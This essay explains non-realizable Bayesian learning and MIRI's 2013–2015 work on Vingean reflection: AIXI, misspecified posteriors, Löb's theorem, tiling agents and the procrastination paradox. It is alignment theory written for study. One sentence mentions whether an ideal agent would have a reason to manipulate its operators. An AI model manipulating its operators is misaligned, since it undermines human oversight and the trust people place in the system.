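# Non-Realizability as the Learning-Theoretic Successor to Vingean Reflection

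## Priors, realizability and what goes wrong when the truth is missing

Non-realizability means that a learner's hypotheses do not include the true description of its environment. Statisticians have studied this condition since the 1960s. Vingean reflection is reasoning about, and justifiably trusting, an agent whose exact choices one cannot predict, typically a more intelligent successor that one is about to build or become. It took shape in artificial intelligence research from 2013, beginning with the question of what an agent could mathematically prove about a successor that reasons better than it does.

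Vingean reflection and non-realizability both involve an agent that is smaller than the world it is part of. Such an agent cannot exactly model everything in the world, including a successor smarter than itself. Learning theorists later described this difficulty as a prior that cannot contain the truth. It is not obvious whether this is the same problem restated or a different one, and answering that question requires some concepts from Bayesian statistics.

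### Learning with the truth in the class

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it takes seriously, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability. Each hypothesis h assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. When evidence e arrives, the learner applies Bayes' rule,

$$P(h|e) = \frac{P(e|h)\,P(h)}{P(e)},$$

so that hypotheses under which the evidence was likely gain weight and the others lose it. The result is the posterior. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever happens.

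A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is one of the hypotheses with positive prior weight. If no hypothesis in the class is the true environment, the problem is non-realizable, and statisticians call the model misspecified. Game theorists call their version of realizability a grain of truth, which is harder to satisfy. Under realizability and some regularity conditions, classical theorems going back to Joseph Doob in 1949 show that the posterior concentrates on the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, stress that a Bayesian learner must give the truth some prior probability before it can learn it. A learner whose prior omits the truth still expects to converge on it, because it assigns probability zero to the data on which it would fail.

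Adding a hypothesis for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because Bayes' rule needs a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody knows how likely the next observation is if the truth is something they haven't thought of. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate that probability, including the extra hypothesis would generally have a large effect on the posterior.

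A learner that also acts is usually judged by its regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory post, defines regret as the expected loss of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in some environment, minus the least expected loss that any policy could achieve there. This is what the agent loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies brings regret towards zero in every environment of the class as the agent cares about an ever longer future. Some classes are unlearnable because they contain traps, which are irreversible mistakes. For example, if the first move leads to either permanent heaven or permanent hell, and a second environment swaps the results of the moves, no policy has low regret in both. Traps are a separate problem from non-realizability.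 Even when a class is learnable, the guarantee covers only environments in the class.

### AIXI and logical omniscience

Could one simply make the class big enough? The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this route about as far as it goes with AIXI, an ideal agent whose prior covers every computable environment, that is, every environment whose behaviour some program can generate. A program q of length ℓ(q) bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action at step k of a life of m steps as

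$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and U is a universal computer. The last sum collects the weight of every program that would produce a given history in response to the agent's actions. The alternating sums and maxima before it pick the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that the agent goes on choosing well. No program can compute this formula. AIXI is therefore missing from every environment in its own class, and it can only learn about worlds made of weaker stuff than itself.

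AIXI's second idealization, which it shares with every textbook Bayesian, is logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of what it believes. Bayes' rule uses P(e|h) as if the agent already had it, but if h is a long program, calculating P(e|h) may take more computing power than the agent has. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this problem can arise even when realizability holds. An agent much smaller than its world might have the correct physics and initial conditions among its hypotheses and still be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow. Likewise, an agent can have its successor's complete source code without knowing what the successor will do.

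### The guarantee that needs no truth

Suppose that no hypothesis in the class is true. One guarantee still holds, and it has a very short proof.

Under log loss, a forecaster's loss on each observation is −log₂ of the probability it had given to that observation. The loss is almost zero for a confident correct forecast, one bit for a 50% forecast, and infinite if the forecaster gave probability zero to something that then happens. Because the probabilities of successive observations multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to x.

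A Bayesian learner with prior π forecasts with the mixture M(x) = Σ π(h)·h(x). No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: M(x) ≥ π(h)·h(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log₂(1/π(h)) bits. If h has a prior weight of 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however many observations the learner makes. Over a million observations, that averages at most 0.00001 bits per observation.

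The proof doesn't depend on where x came from, so the source could be uncomputable, or an adversary who reads each forecast before choosing the next observation. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in them. On this reading, AIXI doesn't have to assume that the world is computable, because in any world it predicts about as well as the best computable predictor.

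The weakness is that the guarantee is relative. If the best expert is poor, the learner may be just as poor.

### Two wrong coins

Suppose a learner observes repeated flips of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, equally weighted at the start, that heads has probability 0.6 or that it has probability 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by ln 1.5, about 0.405, with equal chances. This is a symmetric random walk, which repeatedly passes every bound in both directions, so the learner keeps switching between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

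The swings grow with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, a typical distance from zero is 0.405 × 100, or about 40 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), which corresponds to odds of roughly 10¹⁷ to one. At that point, there is about a 91% chance that the learner assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two wrong coins.

The learner's first forecast was exactly right, since half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4 is 0.5, but learning made its later forecasts worse. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked through the same phenomenon in a blog post, *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), using bell curves instead of coins. There too, the prior forecast matches the true distribution.

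Yet the bounded-loss guarantee holds throughout. Each wrong coin loses on average ½·log₂(0.25/0.24), or about 0.03 bits, per flip relative to the truth, which comes to about 294 bits over 10,000 flips. The learner loses at most one bit more than the better of the two coins, so log loss barely penalizes wild overconfidence about which of two bad theories is right.

Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proved a version with ranges in place of points. The learner splits its prior equally between two theories, that the probability of heads is above ½ + c and that it is below ½ − c, for some fixed c. After many fair tosses, the posterior for either theory is near 0 or near 1, with equal chances. Autzen thinks a good method would stay near one half, because the two theories are equally far from the truth. That seems a reasonable thing to want, but the swings are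 correct given a prior that ruled out everything except these two theories, so the fault is in the hypothesis class.

A practising statistician would notice the misfit. The 0.6 coin would give about 6,000 heads in 10,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 50, so a count near 5,000 is some twenty standard deviations off. Gelman and Shalizi recommend this sort of check, in which one simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. They say explicitly that the check stands outside Bayesian updating. A machine could run it too, but deciding what to do after the check fails is much harder, because Bayes' rule has no step for inventing a new hypothesis.

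### The long run when every hypothesis is wrong

The two-coin example is a case of a general result for independent observations, proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966). Let d(h) be the average extra log loss per observation that hypothesis h incurs relative to the truth (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and let d* be its smallest value in the class. After n observations, the posterior weight of h has shrunk roughly like exp(−n(d(h) − d*)), with d in nats. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense. Berk showed that there may be more than one of them and that the posterior need not settle down among them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which it does settle on a single point, and *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and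 van der Vaart, 2006) extends the concentration result to infinite-dimensional models.

Endless switching between the two coins depends on an exact tie. If we replace the 0.6 coin with a 0.59 coin, the log-odds drift in its favour by about 0.004 nats a flip. At 10,000 flips the drift is only about as large as the random swings, but at a million it is ten times as large, and the posterior settles on the 0.59 coin for good. Autzen makes the same point about his ranges and calls this case more benign, though the learner still ends up certain of something false.

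If the source is less regular, the learner can keep switching even without a tie between its hypotheses. Suppose the source gives one head, then ten tails, then a hundred heads, and so on, with each run ten times as long as the last. At the end of every long run, about ten elevenths of all flips so far agree with that run. The learner is then overwhelmingly confident in the coin that the next run will contradict, and changing 0.6 to 0.59 doesn't prevent this.

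*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) drops the assumption of independent observations. It proves that the posterior still concentrates on the least-divergent hypotheses, provided that each hypothesis's log-likelihood ratio against the truth, averaged over time, converges to a fixed limit. This condition, known in information theory as the asymptotic equipartition property, is an ergodicity assumption, meaning that one long stretch of experience has to be representative of the process. Shalizi allows the limit to differ between ergodic components, the separate regimes in which a process might permanently find itself, but he finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if the likelihood's past performance were no guide to the future. If the world contains other learners, who change as they learn, there is no obvious reason to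 expect such a limit.

His theorem also needs conditions on how the prior relates to the data source. These cannot be checked from the prior alone, so nobody could certify a learner's prior in advance for an unknown world. Bervoets, Faure and Renou draw a more radical conclusion from Berk's setting, arguing that a lone learner may do better by departing from Bayes' rule when no candidate matches the true process.

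### Good predictions, bad actions

Demski and Garrabrant list what else can fail without realizability. Probabilities may be uncalibrated. Estimates may be arbitrarily bad, both for simple statistics such as a mean and for latent variables, the hidden quantities a model uses to explain the data. The learner may misidentify causal structure.

Calibration is the easiest of these to see. When the two-coin learner assigns a 60% chance to heads, heads comes up half the time. In another example from Shalizi's blog post, a learner is certain that the data have variance 1 and estimates only their mean, but the true variance is 2. The learner finds the correct mean but becomes certain of the wrong bell curve, and its 95% intervals work out to cover about 83% of the data.

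A learner can be wrong about the structure of a source even when its forecasts are perfect in the limit. In Shalizi's paper, a source produces 1s only in runs of even length, separated by runs of 0s of any length. The learner considers only models in which the next symbol depends on a finite number of previous ones and no transition is impossible. Every such model is false, but the class contains models arbitrarily close to the truth, and the learner's forecasts converge to the right ones. However, the learner always believes that the pattern 0, 1, 0 is possible, although the source can never produce it.

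These errors matter more for an agent that acts than log loss suggests. Suppose an agent has noticed that umbrellas and wet streets go together, and its hypothesis class contains "umbrellas wet the streets" and "wet streets bring out umbrellas" but no hypothesis that includes rain. It may predict wet streets from umbrellas, and umbrellas from wet streets, very well. But if it settles on the first hypothesis and wants a wet street, it will open umbrellas, which won't wet the street. Log loss scores only forecasts of what actually happened, while choosing an action also depends on forecasts of what would happen under other actions.

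A learner whose forecasts are only slightly wrong can still lose money indefinitely by betting on them. If the two-coin learner is offered a bet before every flip, it can risk a dollar to win 80 cents on whichever side it likes. When it is nearly sure of the 0.6 coin, its forecasts are only 0.03 bits per flip worse than the true probabilities, but it values a bet on heads at plus 8 cents when the bet is really worth minus 10. It will accept most of the time, sometimes betting on heads and sometimes on tails, and will keep losing an average of 10 cents per bet however much data it collects, whereas it would lose nothing by refusing every bet.

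Low regret on the environments in the class doesn't guarantee low regret outside it either. *Performance guarantees* describes a policy for choosing between two actions, one of which is always worse. The policy takes the bad action as long as the observed bits alternate perfectly, then switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. Suppose the class contains only environments in which each observation depends, with fixed odds, on the current action. The pattern soon breaks in all of them, so the policy's regret across the class is tiny. If the bits are fair coin flips, for example, it takes the bad action three times on average. But in an environment where the bits always alternate, it takes the bad action forever. If the class is enlarged to all environments with finitely many hidden states, each reachable from every other, the same problem arises with a more complex sequence,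 such as one that marks the square-free numbers.

Even the policy that is best on average under the prior can behave like this. In another example from the post, the observations spell out a message in Morse code promising a long reward if the agent keeps taking the worse action until a certain turn. The reward never comes, and a new message arrives with an apology and another promise. Under a suitable prior, the optimal policy repeatedly acts on these false promises through a substantial part of its life, although no hypothesis in its class contains a trap. Both examples are contrived, and they don't show that any realistic training process would produce such an agent. They do show that, without further assumptions, no general theorem can guarantee that good behaviour in environments inside the class extends to environments outside it.

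Acting also changes what the learner sees. Economists have studied this closely because people and firms often act on wrong models. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent that picks an action each period, observes the consequence and updates, and whose actions sometimes never converge. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify the possible outcomes with two models under Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Beliefs may settle on one model, or they may keep fluctuating with a stable long-run distribution, even with infinite data. This could happen without any tie between the models. If acting on each wrong model produces the data that fit it worst, the agent will keep switching between them.

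AIXI's predictions have the bounded-loss guarantee in any world, but Demski and Garrabrant report that every known optimality result for its actions assumes realizability. One such result, which is close to true by definition, covers environments drawn from AIXI's own prior. Another covers a Thompson-sampling variant in environments that behave like some program with access to random bits. Demski and Garrabrant are bothered that AIXI satisfies the assumption only by being far larger than anything it has to learn about, whereas an agent that has to reason about a smarter successor is in the opposite position. They are not much worried that the real world might be uncomputable.

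## 2013–2015: trusting a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

An agent that builds a successor smarter than itself has to decide whether to run it without knowing exactly what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, faced the same problem. They could not have predicted its move in every position, since anyone who could do that would also have been a world-class player. According to *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, they were still justified in believing that Deep Blue was trying to win and was going about it effectively, because they had reasoned about how it searched through possible continuations.

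Deep Blue's programmers had its code and could in principle have traced its calculations by hand. But it examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person checking one position per second would have needed more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, emphasized how hard it would be for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Vingean principle after him in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares then wrote a technical report on the principle, which MIRI announced in January 2015. *Vingean Reflection* argues that an agent able to predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so agents have to reason about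 smarter successors' actions in abstract terms.

The principle rules out predicting the successor's choices "in detail", meaning across the whole range of situations in which it is the better thinker. It still allows predictions of some individual choices and of results. Any club player can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and someone who knows nothing about chess can safely bet on Deep Blue to beat a beginner.

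There are therefore two parts to the problem: the designer can't predict the successor's choices, and it still needs a good reason to trust them. Researchers at MIRI put both requirements into a rule about logical form, which Arbital gives as talking about the successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers". A quantifier is an expression like "for every" or "there is". If A is the designer, B its successor and G the goal, then A should aim to establish

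$$\text{for every action } b:\quad \text{if B does } b, \text{ then } b \text{ leads to } G.$$

This says that whatever B does, the goal is met, without naming any particular action. (Doing nothing has to count as an action, or a successor that never moved would pass trivially.)

An agent faces the same problem even if it never builds a new machine, because its later self also counts as a successor. Arbital's example is a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know in advance what it will think, or it wouldn't need the minute, but it expects the extra thought to help it win.

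### Why a perfect reasoner never meets the problem

The standard model of a rational agent is an expected utility maximizer, which calculates the probability-weighted average value of each option and chooses the option with the highest average. For decisions over many steps, the textbook method is backward induction. The agent starts with the last step and finds the best action for every history that could have led there. It then does the same for each earlier step, back to the present, using what it has already worked out about how it would act later.

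Suppose an agent will act ten times, each time choosing between two actions and then seeing one of two observations, and that it plans every choice before its first move. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories before the tenth action, and the agent picks an action for each of them. It does the same for the 65,536 histories before the ninth action, and so on back to the single starting point, which makes 349,525 choices in total. Its later self only carries out these choices, so it can't be smarter than the agent that started. AIXI also works out all its future choices before its first action.

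If the successor is a separate machine with its own code, logical omniscience has the same effect. A program's code determines what it does in a given situation, so an agent that knows the code and every consequence of its beliefs also knows what the successor would do there. It can check each situation in turn and approve the successor if the results are good enough. The agent may still be uncertain whether it will rain, but it knows how the successor would respond to rain. An optimal policy that the agent knows is one it can predict, so the first part of the problem disappears. The second part then needs no general principle of trust, because the agent has checked every choice itself.

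This is why Fallenstein and Soares concluded, in the abstract that MIRI published, that expected utility maximization fails to reflect the Vingean principle. They object that an ideal agent that already reasons perfectly can improve only by observing more of the world, so it doesn't help in studying an agent that is trying to improve its own reasoning. They don't object merely because nobody could run backward induction on a real problem, since ideal agents that nobody can run are still useful for many questions, such as whether an agent would have a reason to manipulate its operators.

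Researchers needed a model of an agent that knows general facts about a program without knowing its outputs. Existing proposals for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, the obvious candidate, didn't yet describe abstract reasoning about programs too demanding to run. (In 2016, logical induction gave a reasoner a form of trust in its own future probabilities.) Formal proof already provided part of what was needed. For example, one can prove that a program which doubles its input will always print an even number, without running it.

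### What the designer would have to prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built their model on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of a draft of their 2013 paper, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original work and refined it at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and one in April 2013. The straightforward design doesn't tile, for a reason that comes from mathematical logic.

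Let T be a formal theory, meaning a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. T must be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A common choice is ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can do nearly all of their work. Agent A takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to its goal G.

Suppose A runs a dam, and its goal G is to keep the town downstream dry. A has designed a controller B, which runs on a much faster computer and finds better plans. B has the same goal and, like A, takes an action b only if T proves "b leads to G". Should A hand over the dam to B?

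It seems as if this ought to be easy. By reading B's code, A can prove in T that

$$\text{for every } b:\quad \text{if B does } b, \text{ then T proves ``}b \text{ leads to } G\text{''.}$$

What A needs is the same statement without the words "T proves". So the missing link is

$$\text{for every } b:\quad \text{if T proves ``}b \text{ leads to } G\text{''}, \text{ then } b \text{ leads to } G.$$

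A treats each theorem it finds as true, so every time it acts, it relies on something like the soundness of T, the general claim that whatever T proves is true. A can use theorems one at a time in this way, but T cannot prove that all of its theorems are true.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", T also proves φ. So the only statements for which T can prove its own proofs reliable are those it proves anyway.

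The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but doesn't prove φ. Let U be the theory T with "not φ" added as an axiom. U is consistent, because a contradiction in U would give a proof of φ in T. U proves both the conditional and "not φ", so it proves that T doesn't prove φ. U also proves that this is equivalent to U being consistent. U therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. So if T proves the conditional, T must also prove φ.

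In the dam example, the theorem means that for any action b, A can get the missing link in T only if T already proves "b leads to G". If b is a good plan, A has to find the proof that b works, which is the job it wanted to give to B. If b is a terrible plan, such as opening every gate in a storm, there is no such proof to find, so A would have to show that B won't do b. The natural argument is that T doesn't prove that opening every gate keeps the town dry. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that T fails to prove even one statement would show that T is consistent, which A can't do in T either.

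If A has enough time, it can trace B's search for a proof step by step and see what B finds, but then A has predicted B. The Löbian obstacle leaves A without a general argument for trusting B, so A can approve B only by checking its actions one by one, which, by the Vingean principle, A can't do for a smarter successor.

A's theory could include the missing link as an extra axiom that the theory itself is sound, but this would make the theory inconsistent. For the statement "0 = 1", the axiom implies that if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves 0 = 1. An agent using it could prove that any action leads to the goal, including opening every gate in the storm.

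The model already requires a proof of safety for each proposed change, so another suggestion, that A should demand one, adds nothing. Löb's theorem blocks the general argument for a whole kind of change, the kind that keeps the same goal and the same standard of proof. A self-improving agent would presumably make this kind of change most often, so the obstacle is more serious than some readers thought when they took it to be that a few safe changes have no proof.

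### An agent with a fallback

There is a gap in the dam example. If B finds no proof for any action, it leaves the gates as they are, and nobody has proved that this keeps the town dry. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, avoid this by comparing actions with a default. Their agent sees an observation o and has a fallback policy, which may be as simple as doing nothing. It also has a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts, which proposes an action a along with a proof in T that

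$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, \pi_{fb}(o)),$$

where EU is expected utility and π_fb(o) is the fallback action. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent does a, and otherwise it does the fallback action. Anybody who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however bad the suggester is.

The agent's possible actions include changing its own code. Suppose action a replaces the agent with a new one of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester and a new fallback. To approve the change, the old agent would reason in three steps. First, the value of a is the average value of what the new agent will do over the observations it might make. Second, if the new agent always used its fallback, this average would be at least as high as the value of the old agent's fallback now. Third, whatever the new agent actually does is at least as good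 as its own fallback. The first two steps are ordinary facts about the environment, which Fallenstein and Soares assume T can prove. The third is the argument from the previous paragraph that persuaded the designers to build the agent, but the agent can't use it because it depends on believing T's theorems.

If T contained the assumption that T is sound, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

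In this model, the function EU contains nearly everything the agent knows about its environment, and the model treats it as correct. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory but never has to calculate its values. Its difficulty is therefore in trusting deductions it hasn't made itself, whereas in a non-realizable setting the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. But Fallenstein and Soares took the general framework from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who had dropped AIXI's separation between agent and world. An agent in that framework sees its own later versions as part of the environment and has to convince itself that they will behave well.

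Fallenstein and Soares also applied their analysis to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Such a machine can't approve another Gödel machine using the same theory. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one possible.

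### Descending theories

A theory can prove a weaker theory sound. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post introducing an alternative approach, describes the difficulty roughly as mathematical systems being able to trust only weaker ones. This suggests a workaround, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed in their paper. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating the same about T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a certain kind of very large infinite set), which logicians often assume anyway.

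If the first agent starts with T₂, it can prove that T₁'s theorems are true, so it can approve a second agent that acts on proofs in T₁. The second agent can approve a third, which acts on proofs in T₀. The third agent can work towards the goal, but it has no weaker theory in the chain to pass on, so it can't use this argument to approve a successor. Starting with T₂ therefore allows two handovers. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times.

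The later agents needn't be worse at thinking. The agent with T₀ may run on a far faster computer than the agent with T₂ and find proofs that the earlier agent would never have found in the time available, so the workaround respects the Vingean principle. But each agent accepts less mathematics than the one before it. For example, the first agent can prove that ZFC is consistent but the third can't, so the third would have to reject a plan whose safety depended on that fact, even though the first could have approved it.

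Starting with a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. One can combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single theory that proves each of them sound. An agent with the combined theory can give its successor T₁₀₀₀ or any other numbered theory, but the countdown from there is finite. Extending the numbering past the finite numbers with ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

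Fallenstein and Soares did not find this workaround particularly satisfactory. It seems to solve the problem for a designer who wants to build one successor, but not for an agent that expects to keep improving. The alternative, letting every agent trust the next one without using up a supply of theories, fails in a different way.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button or do nothing, in which case it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. Because it trusts its later self, it reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found a sound argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never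 presses the button.

Each agent's trust depends on the trust of the one after it, and nothing in the sequence justifies that trust. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes the flaw to constructing a sequence of logical systems, each of which considers the next one sound. In a sequence of ten agents, the tenth would have nobody to defer to and would press the button, so the ninth would be right to rely on it. An endless sequence has no final agent that has to press the button.

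Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle has a benefit here. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't prove that its later self will get the button pressed, so it presses the button now. They conclude that the obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, another Alignment Forum post, describes the same dilemma: the strongest ways of restoring trust lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to procrastinating forever.

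*The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that rules out the full version of one possible escape, a sequence of different theories in which each trusts the next but none trusts itself. If there is an infinite series of theories extending ordinary arithmetic, and each proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which means that none of them is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on.

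To see why in the button example, suppose agent i uses the theory Tᵢ and presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that some later agent will. Tᵢ proves that either agent i+1 presses the button or Tᵢ₊₁ proves that a still later agent will. Tᵢ also proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, so in the second case a later agent does press it. Tᵢ therefore proves that some agent after i presses the button, and agent i doesn't press it. The same is true for every i, so nobody ever presses the button, and every theory has proved something false.

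A consistent theory can prove this falsehood because it may describe a structure with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, the button is pressed at a time given by one of these extra numbers, which is later than every ordinary time.

### Trusting a successor about some things

The theorem concerns theories that prove each other completely sound. Fallenstein showed that a more limited kind of trust can continue indefinitely, by constructing an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next is right about any statement that something holds at every time, provided a computer could check each time separately. An example is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to t". An agent using one of these theories can approve a successor that uses the next, and so on.

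"The button gets pressed at some time" doesn't have this form because no finite wait can refute it, whereas a single bad event refutes a claim that the world always survives. So this kind of trust covers promises never to do something but not promises to do something eventually, and this gap allows procrastination.

Fallenstein and Soares extended it to a large class of goals by using discounting, in which later rewards count for less. Suppose that the reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) and is never more than 1 before discounting. Then everything after step 10 adds up to at most 2^(−10), or about a thousandth. In general, write γ_t for the weight of step t, u_t for the expected reward at step t under a proposed action, and v_t for the expected reward under the fallback. The proposed action is at least as good as the fallback if and only if, for all m and n,

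$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t u_t + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t v_t.$$

The left side assumes the best possible rewards for the proposed action after step m, and the right side assumes no rewards for the fallback after step n. If the action is worse, the inequality fails once m and n are large enough, because the optimistic assumption adds less to the left side as m grows. So if the rewards and weights are computable rational numbers, "at least as good as the fallback" becomes a claim that a computer could check for one pair of m and n at a time, which is the form that Fallenstein's theories can trust.

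The agent with the button does not discount future value in this way. Two histories can be identical for a million steps and still differ completely in value, because the agent presses the button at step 1,000,001 in one and never presses it in the other. If the value of pressing it halved with each step of delay, waiting would be worth at most half as much as pressing now, and a sound theory could never prove that waiting was just as good.

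It's not clear how serious a limitation the restriction to discounted goals is. Few people who want a bridge built would be indifferent between having it next year and in a billion years. But discounting can't be used merely as a technical device, since an agent that halves the value of the future at every step will sacrifice a great deal later for a small gain now.

### How much of this depends on proofs

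People rely on their future selves without proving anything about them, and nobody at MIRI expected a practical agent to decide everything by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares call the assumption that an agent does so unrealistic, but defend it because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, an agent that wants very high confidence in a successor's code would probably use some kind of formal logic, and similar problems are likely to appear in other frameworks.

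The evidence on this last point is mixed. Löb's theorem is about proving that one's proofs are always right, and an agent that settles for probabilities needn't claim that. It might simply judge that its successor is 99.9% reliable and hand it control of the dam. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he gave no result showing that such agents would tile. The paper sketches some results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

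The procrastination paradox has proved harder to avoid. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz developed a probabilistic logic to try to get around the obstacle. A reasoner using this logic assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and can be accurate about them to within any margin of error, however small. Fallenstein and Soares report that the logic is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

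A fixed amount of doubt would prevent this failure. An agent that gives its later self a 99.9% chance of pressing the button will press it now, because pressing it now is certain to work. This doesn't tell the agent how to arrive at 99.9% when it can't follow the successor's reasoning, so it isn't a general theory of trust. But it suggests that the Löbian obstacle depends more on the demand for proof than the paradox does. The paradox requires only that an agent trusts its successor enough to leave the job to it, and that nothing makes the successor do it.

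By the end of this period, researchers had solutions that dealt with both example problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection*, a post written after a summer workshop at MIRI, calls these solutions "by no means satisfactory" and says that having them made it harder to see what was still wrong. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, had separate headings for Vingean reflection, logical uncertainty and realistic world-models. The question of what an agent's hypotheses should contain when the agent is itself part of the world belonged under world-models.

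## Putting the agent back into its own prior: from grain of truth (1993) to self-predicting agents (2025)

If an agent is part of the world, a true description of the world has to include the agent and anyone trying to predict it. Game theorists faced this problem two decades before MIRI did, because a player often has to predict opponents who are also predicting the player. One approach is to keep realizability by finding a hypothesis class large enough to contain agents that reason with that same class.

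### Learning to play an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could do better by switching while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching. Classical game theory assumes that rational players play an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how they come to know each other's strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer offered an explanation based on Bayesian learning.

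Kalai and Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, has a prior over the other players' strategies and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, then for any ε there is almost surely a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

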